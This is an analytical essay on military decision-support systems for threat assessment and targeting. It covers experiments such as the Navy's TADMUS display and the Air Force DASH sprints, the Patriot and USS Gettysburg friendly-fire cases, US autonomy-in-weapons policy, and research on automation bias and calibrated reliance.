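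Hutchins and Duffy had left open whether trained crews show confirmation bias. A 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath, which Hutchins and colleagues cite, tested naval personnel at their normal duties and found strong evidence of confirmation bias, along with other biases.

The designers decided that their system should "support rather than aid (automate)" decisions, and should not filter or heavily process the data. They drew on the distinction between command displays, which give an instruction such as "engage" without reasons, and status displays, which give the facts from which the operator can draw the conclusion. An officer who receives only an instruction has to work out the reasons for it before he can responsibly obey it. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments by Andre and Wickens in which people did better with status displays. Officers who had tried early versions of the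 Navy's display also wanted the raw data at hand before any decision to fire.

### The modules and the errors they were meant to prevent

Morrison and colleagues describe a version that fills two touch screens. A map on the left side uses colours and shapes to show each contact's identity and threat. Each of the other modules addresses a particular weakness that the researchers had seen in the simulator.

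The track profile reduces how much an officer has to remember. Older consoles showed a contact's current height and speed as numbers, so the officer had to remember earlier readings to know how they were changing. The track profile plots height against distance from the ship and draws the contact's past path, replaying it each time the officer selects that contact. It also draws the zones that the contact's weapons and the ship's own weapons can reach. The officer can see in one picture what the aircraft has been doing, whether it could hit the ship and whether the ship could hit it. A nearby summary panel has an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or level, which the crew of Vincennes got wrong.

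Even this picture involves a judgement, because it draws the zone around the contact at its worst-case weapon range. This is prudent, but it can make an unarmed aircraft look threatening. A menu partly makes up for this by letting the officer redraw the display from another friendly ship's position to check whether the aircraft is heading for someone else.

The response manager was designed to help crews avoid omitting required actions. It charts the actions that the ship's orders specify for the selected type of contact, such as warning it, jamming its radar or readying the ship's defences. Each action has a bar on a distance scale, and the ends of the bar mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would be effective. A pointer shows where the contact is now, and colours distinguish the actions the crew has taken from those it has not. For instance, if an action is effective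 between 40 and 20 nautical miles, the crew has two and a half minutes to take it against a contact approaching at 480 knots.

Hutchins and colleagues describe this module as a mixture of both sorts of display, because the bar names an action and the pointer shows why to take it now. They did not want to encourage a "checklist mentality". The chart could encourage one, because it depends on an earlier judgement about what the contact is. If that judgement is wrong, the officer sees a row of unfinished actions that suit a different aircraft, and choosing not to take them looks like forgetting to.

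Following orders can take more time than a crew has. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, give the example of a rule requiring a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it. In a narrow sea like the Persian Gulf, the aircraft may be close enough to fire before it leaves that airspace. The researchers used the display to replay and pause such moments after an exercise, so that a team could agree on what to do the next time.

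A row of priority buttons along the bottom of the screens was meant to stop officers from fixing on one contact and missing another. Each button shows the main data on one contact, and a simple algorithm orders the buttons from most urgent on the left to least urgent on the right. When a contact becomes more urgent, its button moves, which draws the officer's attention. A small light on the button shows whether there has been a new alert since the officer last looked. Alerts show their age instead of the clock time, because officers wanted to know the age and could not spare the attention to calculate it.

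The basis for assessment module supports story generation. It shows whether the system rates a contact a threat or a non-threat, along with the evidence for and against that rating and the assumptions it requires. For example, rating a contact a threat may require assuming that it is armed, and a captain who sees that assumption on the screen may send a friendly aircraft to look. The officer can also call up the opposite rating and see the same data arranged around it. The designers hoped to counter the habit of forming one idea from early data and defending it. They had some evidence that this could work. In a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit reduced confirmation bias.

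Unlike a person who builds a story, the module only assigns each piece of data to one of a fixed set of conclusions that its designers chose in advance. An officer might suspect that a pilot is defecting or only wants to harass the ship, and neither possibility fits neatly under "threat" or "non-threat". A well-disguised attacker can also produce plenty of data for the "against" column.

The earlier version also had a module that compared each measurement with typical values, as described in the discussion of if-then rules. In principle, it gave the most direct support for feature matching, the strategy behind 87% of the exchanges. Officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. Officers did rate the track profile highly, which supports the same strategy by letting them see the pattern, so experts apparently want to do the matching themselves.

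### Eight teams with and without the aid

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid with eight expert teams, each centred on a captain and a tactical action officer. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many contacts and little time, two with only their usual displays and two with the aid as well. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. At set moments, they asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts scored whether the team took the actions that the rules of engagement called for.

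| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical contacts named late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Warnings and radar illuminations | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

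The gain in naming contacts came early in the scenarios, when it was most useful, because a captain who notices a dangerous aircraft sooner has more responses to choose from. By the end of a scenario, the critical contacts were probably obvious without help.

The result for warnings and illuminations is harder to interpret. Illuminating a contact means pointing a fire-control radar at it, which its pilot may take as the start of an attack. The researchers had expected better-informed teams to take such provocative steps later. When they found no difference, several of their experts argued that these steps were a poor measure, because a captain who understands the situation clearly may rightly hold back. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after the result, and a difference in either direction could have counted in the aid's favour.

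The analysis of what team members said to one another is perhaps the most convincing part of the study. About a fifth of all communications served to clear up confusion. With the aid, teams asked fewer questions about speed, height and radar signals, all of which it displayed. They asked as many as before about a contact's position on the map and its response to warnings, which the tested version did not show. This pattern suggests that the officers were using the displayed information, since general enthusiasm for a new device would not have reduced only the questions it could answer. Less talk also gives colleagues fewer chances to hear a wrong figure and correct it.

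Eight teams is a small sample, and the drop in exchanges of sensor data was only just significant, with a test value of 2.16 against a threshold of 2.13. The calculation also appears to have treated two comparisons from each team as independent, although the same people took part in both. The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual modules, and they tested an earlier version without the built-in map. None of the reported performance measures counted attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. The claim that the basis-for-assessment module would prevent such attacks rested on the officers' ratings, but in the scenarios the officers looked mostly at the upper half of the display, which did not contain that module.

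The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, but they also wanted the power to override its priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the way people reason in steps. An officer first settles an intermediate point, such as how urgent a contact is, and then uses it to interpret everything else. If the aid's assessment of that point differs, the rest of its display follows from a premise the officer rejects. The request also shows that the aid, though designed to leave decisions to people, was already making some of the smaller ones by ordering and labelling the contacts.

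Later work did not settle how much the aid helps. Schmorrow (1998) tested the improved version against three goals in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*. Participants missed the goal of completing 90% of their tasks and did not find the system easy enough to use. They met the satisfaction goal, however, and all said they enjoyed working with the system, so satisfaction ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether people can operate it. Johnston and colleagues planned the programme's final experiment to compare eight six-person teams that had both the aid and new training with eight that had neither. This design could not separate the display's effect from that of the training, although five other teams had used the aid without the training in a pilot.

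### Aids that propose the response

Many current designs help with a later step, deciding what to do. The US Air Force has tested such software since 2025 in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military team write software alongside air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in a fight, and then compare results with and without the software. The officers mostly plan against objects that someone has already identified, so the experiments are more relevant to choosing a response than to recognising a threat.

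In the first sprint, in spring 2025, the software had to determine which actions against an object were possible, permitted and desirable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the software. The second sprint, that summer, was about choosing the best weapon for a given target. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gave more modest numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In the third sprint, in September 2025,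 the software produced whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the results.

| Sprint | People alone | Software, or people with software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: possible actions | Baseline | Decisions in a seventh of the time, three times as many valid solutions | Software erred about as often as people |
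| Second: weapon for a target (Claude's figures) | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options | Some options not viable |
| Third: course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best software |

The gain in speed is so large that flaws in the method are unlikely to account for all of it, but the figures for quality need more caution. For the third sprint, Henley compares the best of the competing programs with typical human performance, and gives neither the programs' average nor the number of plans the judges assessed. In the first sprint, people practised on one scenario before they received the software, a problem the Navy researchers avoided by varying the order. All of these are early results that the organisers themselves announced.

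Claude's example of a bad option was a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a target under cloud, because the software had ignored the weather. In the third sprint the simulation still did not fully include weather, so the staff introduced its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. A plan could therefore count as viable in the simulation without being tested against the kind of weather the software had failed to consider a few weeks earlier.

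More options also mean more checking. In the second sprint, two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer would need 50 minutes to look through all 300 at ten seconds each. In practice the officer will look at only a handful from the top of the list, so the ranking matters as much as the options.

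Klein's account suggests a further difficulty. Experts under pressure usually consider one response at a time, and a menu of ten brings back the slow comparison they had learned to skip. This is less of a problem for tasks like these, because a job that takes people 16 or 19 minutes is closer to planning than to recognition, and a planner can use a good draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a foundation to build on. An officer with only 20 seconds will probably accept or discard such a draft as it is, but 20 minutes is enough time to find and fix what is missing.

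In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions so that each program's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later completed five or six with the software. The analysis was still under way when Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described only early trends towards faster decisions in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Intermediate conclusions matter more in such a chain than they did on the Navy's display, because an error in the first step passes into the choice of weapon and then into the plan.

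### Showing soldiers how unsure the machine is

Soldiers using aided target recognition have far less time than users of any of these planning tools. The software draws a box around a person or vehicle in a soldier's sight and may label it friendly or enemy. Because it does poorly on things unlike its training examples, designers have looked for ways to show how likely it is to be right. Percentages are easy to misread, and people often understand "8 out of 10" better than "80%", especially if they are not used to working with numbers.

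*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes a test of two such displays in virtual reality. Thirty-six American soldiers took part, and the analysis covered 29. A uniformed figure walked down a street towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant had to decide from the figure's camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns on some figures to make them harder to identify. Participants also had to watch the windows for a civilian.

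In one condition, participants saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second, so the display fluctuated when the estimate was uncertain. The estimate became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. The dots were less precise than the bar, since an estimate of 75% lit eight dots.

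The researchers expected both the dots and the bar to improve accuracy, and the dots to do best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, which was 40% for figures that started far away and 30% for near ones. However, the kind of error changed. With the clearest camouflage and the plain box, participants were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. For distant figures, an estimated 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. The share of wrong "enemy" calls for distant figures was 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar, while "friendly" calls became no more reliable. Participants remained cautious about calling near figures enemies.

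Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted their own eyes at close range and relied more on the machine when they could not see well. That is sensible in principle, but here it removed a habit that protects friendly troops, even though the display was meant to convey doubt. The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimates for the box and the dots have wide, overlapping margins, and the margin printed for the bar does not contain the bar's estimate, so either the estimate or the margin must be wrong. A programming error also delayed distant figures by about a second.

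Timing may be part of the explanation. The researchers had added points and a small risk that the enemy would shoot first, and participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in an earlier version of the experiment. The estimate was at its worst in those first seconds. Seven or eight lit dots showed a soldier the machine's level of uncertainty but not the reasons for it. The Navy's basis for assessment described the missing facts and the assumptions in words so that an officer could check one, but a soldier facing an armed man at 50 metres does not have time to read it.

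## Which parts of the judgement pass to the machine

A display that shows a row of dots above a figure's head leaves the soldier to decide whether to shoot. The Air Force's planning software proposes a weapon, and a ship's close-in gun in automatic mode opens fire by itself. A machine can do nearly all of one part of the work and none of another, so the single scale from manual to automatic on which people often place such systems doesn't fully describe them.

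### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, which is how much of that task the machine does. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-level scale from the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts automatically, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports afterwards.

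Four kinds of military equipment fit the scheme roughly like this:

| System | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar display | High | Low (joins echoes into tracks) | None | None |
| Threat ranking | High | High | None | None |
| Recommended shot | High | High | Level 4, or 5 if approval triggers the shot | None before approval |
| Fire unless vetoed | High | High | Level 6 | High |

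A mode that recommends a shot and one that fires unless the operator vetoes it may use the same sensors, scores and rule for choosing a weapon. But if the operator does nothing, because they are confused or busy with another contact, the system fires only in the second mode.

Threat ranking is classed as analysis, but when an officer has time to examine only the top few contacts, the ranking in effect determines which contacts nobody will examine.

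Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each level of automation mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who approves shots proposed by a machine is checking an answer, which takes different skills from finding one and gives little practice in doing so.

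### Wrong information and wrong advice

The stages also matter because people cope better with a machine's mistakes at some stages than at others. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 participants a targeting exercise in which they had to pick, under time pressure, the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. One form of help supplied relevant information, such as distances, without recommending a pairing. Three others recommended pairings, as a full ranked list, a short list or a single best answer. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

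Reliable help made decisions faster. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, however, accuracy fell more with all three kinds of recommendation than with the information display. With the 60% reliable aid, both information and recommendations reduced accuracy.

The likely reason is that people can accept a finished pairing without looking at anything else. If they receive only a list of distances, they still have to compare them, and may notice as they do so that one figure does not match the map. Checking a pairing properly would mean doing the whole task again, which would use up the time the aid had saved. People also have some reason to stop checking an aid that is right four times out of five.

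The study had only eighteen participants, and the exercise was easier than war in one respect, because they could always find the correct answer in the raw data. A real crew may have only the information its system supplies, and if that information is wrong, it can be just as deadly as wrong advice. Still, the study sensibly recommends that designers who cannot guarantee reliable advice give people information and let them inspect the raw data. The Navy's display designers had reached much the same view a decade earlier.

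### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, divides the work into prediction and judgement, a distinction that applies across the four stages. It defines prediction as using data to fill in missing information, and judgement as deciding which outcomes are worth having and which risks are worth taking. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that artificial intelligence makes prediction easier, which makes judgement and good data more valuable, so humans become more important in war. They think a machine can safely take the whole decision only where the data are good and people can state their judgement clearly in advance. They use the term "premature automation" for cases where the judgement is clear but the data are poor.

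For a contact near a ship, "there is a 30% probability that it will attack" is a prediction, and "30% is enough to fire" is a judgement. The division of labour would be clear if the aid supplied only the prediction and the captain made the judgement.

A threat score weighted by the priority of each defended asset mixes prediction with judgement. Suppose that contact A has a 20% probability of attacking a carrier, to which the force has given a weight of 10, while contact B has a 60% probability of attacking a patrol boat with a weight of 2. An aid that multiplies probability by weight scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.2, so it ranks A first even though B is three times as likely to attack. An officer who reads the list as a ranking of hostility will wrongly conclude that A is more likely to attack, and cannot recover the probabilities unless the display shows them separately. This matters when the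 rules of engagement depend on whether a contact is hostile, because the value of the ship it is approaching is not evidence of hostility. An alarm threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms mixes prediction and judgement in the same way.

The distinction between prediction and judgement still holds in this example, since both terms are needed to describe what went wrong. The example also shows that the person at the console may not be the one judging, even if the machine only predicts. In this case, someone made the judgement months earlier, when choosing the weights. This is consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, in which automation requires people to settle the judgement beforehand. But their conclusion that humans become more important may then apply much more to the people who set the weights than to the operator.

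Designers could display the probability and the stakes separately, which would help, but the prediction would still contain some judgement because somebody has to decide which past cases to label as hostile when training a classifier. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the ICRC warns that biased output could put people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers, at greater risk. If the people labelling the images treated every armed man as a fighter, the "probability of hostility" would include their view of who may be attacked.

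### The argument from human approval

Armed forces usually answer such worries by pointing out that a person approves every attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

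1. The weapon does not fire unless the operator approves.
2. The operator has the time to consider the proposal.
3. The operator has the information to tell a good proposal from a bad one.
4. The operator has the competence to use that information.
5. The operator has the authority to refuse.
6. An operator who approves under these conditions has judged the matter personally.

If all six premises are true, every shot depends on a human judgement. Engineers can verify the premise about firing by inspecting the weapon. The premises about time, information, competence and authority depend on the particular crew and circumstances, so no general policy can guarantee them. The final premise is doubtful even in good conditions, because an operator who is able to refuse may approve out of habit. Experiments on reliance show how often this happens.

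The ICRC sets out nearly the same conditions. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge an aid's output, to have enough time to deliberate, and to remain able in practice to disregard the output. Otherwise the human becomes a "rubber stamp". The ICRC sees a particular danger in aids that merge several analyses into one result. People used to identify an object, judge its intent and estimate the harm to civilians in separate steps, but an operator using such an aid decides only whether to rely on it.

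Defenders of approval reasonably reply that operators can have more or less time, information and competence, and that even a hurried check catches some gross mistakes. The aid may also improve these conditions, for instance by noticing an attacker earlier than a tired crew would have. People do sometimes reject a wrong label under pressure. The captain of USS Sides heard the airliner called an F-14 and correctly judged it no threat. The question for any given system is how much of the judgement the operator can exercise, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the available time allows.

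### A budget of 28 seconds

Suppose that a ship's radar first sees an incoming missile at 25 kilometres and the missile flies at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in 25,000 / 900 = 27.8 seconds. The operator does not get all of that. The other figures in this budget are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a short-range defence:

| Item | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Flight of the missile from 25 km to the ship | 27.8 |
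| Less: its last 4.5 km, kept as a safety margin | 5.0 |
| Less: flight of the ship's interceptor out to 4.5 km, also at 900 m/s | 5.0 |
| Less: delay between the order and the launch | 2.0 |
| Less: time to form a track and classify it | 5.0 |
| Left for the operator | 10.8 |

An operator with just under eleven seconds can read a label, glance at height and speed, and perhaps ask one question. That leaves no time to call a neighbouring ship or send an aircraft to look.

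The crew would not have time to fire once, see whether it worked and then fire again. To allow two seconds to assess the first shot and still leave time for a second, the first interceptor would have to meet the missile about 12.6 kilometres from the ship. It would need 14 seconds to get there, so it would have to launch 0.2 seconds before the radar detected the missile. The crew therefore has one decision to make, though it may launch two interceptors together.

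An aircraft at the same distance flying at 250 metres per second would take 100 seconds to arrive, leaving the operator 70 seconds after the same allowances. The time available depends heavily on what the contact is, and the crew often learns that from the machine. If the aid wrongly labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew will have the wrong identification and also believe they have no time to check it.

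A commander who cannot judge each missile in time can still decide in advance to switch on an automatic mode for a set period and area. That is a real judgement, but it covers a class of contacts before anyone has seen them. The approval argument includes the stronger claim that a person judges each contact.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's account of its board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer used the Tornado's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent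 an electronic identification request, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The computer had labelled the aircraft as a missile heading for their own radar, so waiting seemed the most dangerous choice. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had poor information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting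 false alarms. They had the authority to refuse, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement in firing.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command concluded that the unit had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found in its *Report of the Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such procedures would suit a defence against a heavy missile attack. In this war, however, Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms. This is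 a crude estimate, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, but with so few missiles among so many aircraft, even a tiny error rate could be intolerable. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and to have more control.

Of the four conditions on the operator, only authority clearly held for the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had little time, largely because of the wrong label, and it lacked the information and training that might have exposed the error. Its approval added a human decision but very little independent judgement. This case may not be typical, because investigators study the cases that went wrong, not those in which a crew looked at a false missile and held its fire.

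### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after the crew had ejected. The second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the other jet. A year later the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation, which Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises.

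The information premise had begun to fail weeks earlier, when Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft became unreliable. On the night itself the network was down for about three hours, until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis then responded quickly to American strikes, so the force reassigned returning strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors. Members of his crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the force mistook at least one contact for an anti-ship cruise missile, so once again a fast and deadly weapon seemed to be approaching.

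The investigators said that "expectation and false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working contributed to the error. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) also reports that they found too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Gettysburg's crew relied on systems that had been failing for weeks, whereas on USS Vincennes the computers held correct data while the men relied on one another's mistaken reports. The accounts of the Gettysburg investigation mention no machine that recommended the shots, so the danger came from bad information rather than bad advice.

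The investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew. If they are right, the crew together had enough information to justify holding fire, but the captain did not have a clear grasp of it. They found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people who might have objected did not press the point. In the approval argument, "the operator" is one person, but on a warship a petty officer may have the information while the captain has the authority.

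Competence was also in doubt. The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and an official in the strike group wished for a joint exercise longer than two days. Gettysburg had been in the area for only three days.

The captain had the authority to refuse, but refusing carried a risk because Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk from worn equipment and inexperience. His admission fits poorly with a verdict that mainly blames the captain. The captain lost his command for a bad decision, but he had not chosen the training schedule or the state of the identification equipment across the force.

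Headquarters was also slow to stop the engagement. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". A veto is useful only if the person holding it realises within seconds that it is needed.

### What the rules require

The ICRC bases its position on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and requires people to make certain determinations, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the ICRC's view, no technical indicator can replace that judgement, and responsibility for it cannot pass to a machine. Commanders may use aids, and may benefit from them, because the law obliges them to assess information from all available sources. For the same reason, a single aid's output is unlikely to be enough to decide that an object is a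 lawful target. The ICRC suggests checking the output against another source and slowing down where possible. This reading of the law is influential, but some states read it differently.

The U.S. Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last publicly revised in January 2023. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requires neither manual control of the weapon nor a human in the loop (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A person can satisfy the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

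A fire-unless-vetoed mode can therefore comply with the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates the directive's categories to the common phrases about loops. In this mode the human is "on the loop", supervising the weapon and able to stop it. The directive also has a requirement close to the premises about information and competence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Gettysburg's captain had training and a display but still lost track of what was in the air.

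Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum number of seconds or amount of evidence.

Most decision aids fall outside the directive because it covers only weapon systems. An aid built into a weapon's fire control presumably falls under it, while a separate program that proposes targets does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this exclusion a critical gap. They argue that an aid that does not fire does not necessarily preserve human judgement, because it shapes the choice before the human sees it. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, human review of every target the system generates, readable records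 of the system's reasoning, and a legal review of the aid as a means of warfare. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further, arguing that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system.

It is hard to decide which tools a rule should cover, because radar displays and maps also shape the choice. The four stages offer a better test than the label "weapon". A rule could apply to any software that automates the analysis or the choice beyond a certain level when a decision to use force depends on it. The human review that Rosen and Anderson-Samways demand is also difficult when time is short. An analyst with an hour can carefully examine a building proposed as a target, but a gunner with eleven seconds cannot do a comparable check. A rule that required the same review from both would either be ignored or keep the gunner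 from firing in time.

Besides the directive, the Pentagon has softer guidance in a 2021 memo, which sets out six tenets for responsible AI that stress oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects about the tenets and published its findings in October 2026. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300. But the office in charge of the guidance had filled only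 three of its ten posts by February, so close supervision seems unlikely.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should reflect the rapid development of AI and respect the chain of command, and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not say whether the updated directive should cover decision aids.

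A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department to ask how the revision would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He feared that a 90-day deadline left too little time to analyse the risks.

The department had meanwhile changed its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the version approved in April says that in current practice "a human initiates actions", and a chapter on the future foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale, that is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same document acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but leaves the guidance on them to others.

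The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI. The Senate bill is more detailed, and one provision would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Neither bill was certain to pass in that form. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

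The September deadline passed, and no news of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that the department has not issued one, given how quietly it changed the targeting doctrine. Congress should know of any revision, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

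## When operators follow the machine and when they ignore it

An observer usually cannot tell whether an operator who approves a machine's proposal has weighed it or simply gone along with it. Experimenters can find out by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it. Several teams have done this with simulated military tasks since 2022. Their results range from no visible effect on cadets to students changing most of their answers when a robot disagreed with them.

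### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). A gunner makes an error of commission when he fires at a friendly vehicle that his sight has marked as hostile. A crew makes an error of omission when it does not examine an approaching aircraft because the aid has not flagged it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement.

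The crew of USS Vincennes neglected data when they shot down an airliner. They had no advice to reject, because the ship's Aegis system had not identified the aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but neglecting data is a different failure and probably needs a different remedy.

Calibrated reliance means relying on an aid as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. If a question has two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, and the operator and the aid disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the share of similar cases that the operator would get right unaided, q the share that the aid gets right, and b the share that both get right. Then only the aid is right in q − b of these cases, and only the operator is right in p − b. So when they disagree, the operator should follow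 the aid if q is greater than p, and otherwise keep to their own answer.

Suppose that the operator is right in 70% of cases, the aid in 86%, and both in 58%. They disagree in 40% of cases, and the aid is right in 28 of those 40, or 70%. An operator who does not know p and q can go wrong in either direction, and curing one error may make the other worse. Here are 100 such disagreements, in 70 of which the aid is right:

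| The operator's habit | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 80% of the advice, good or bad | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Takes 40% of the advice, good or bad | 12 | 42 | 54 |
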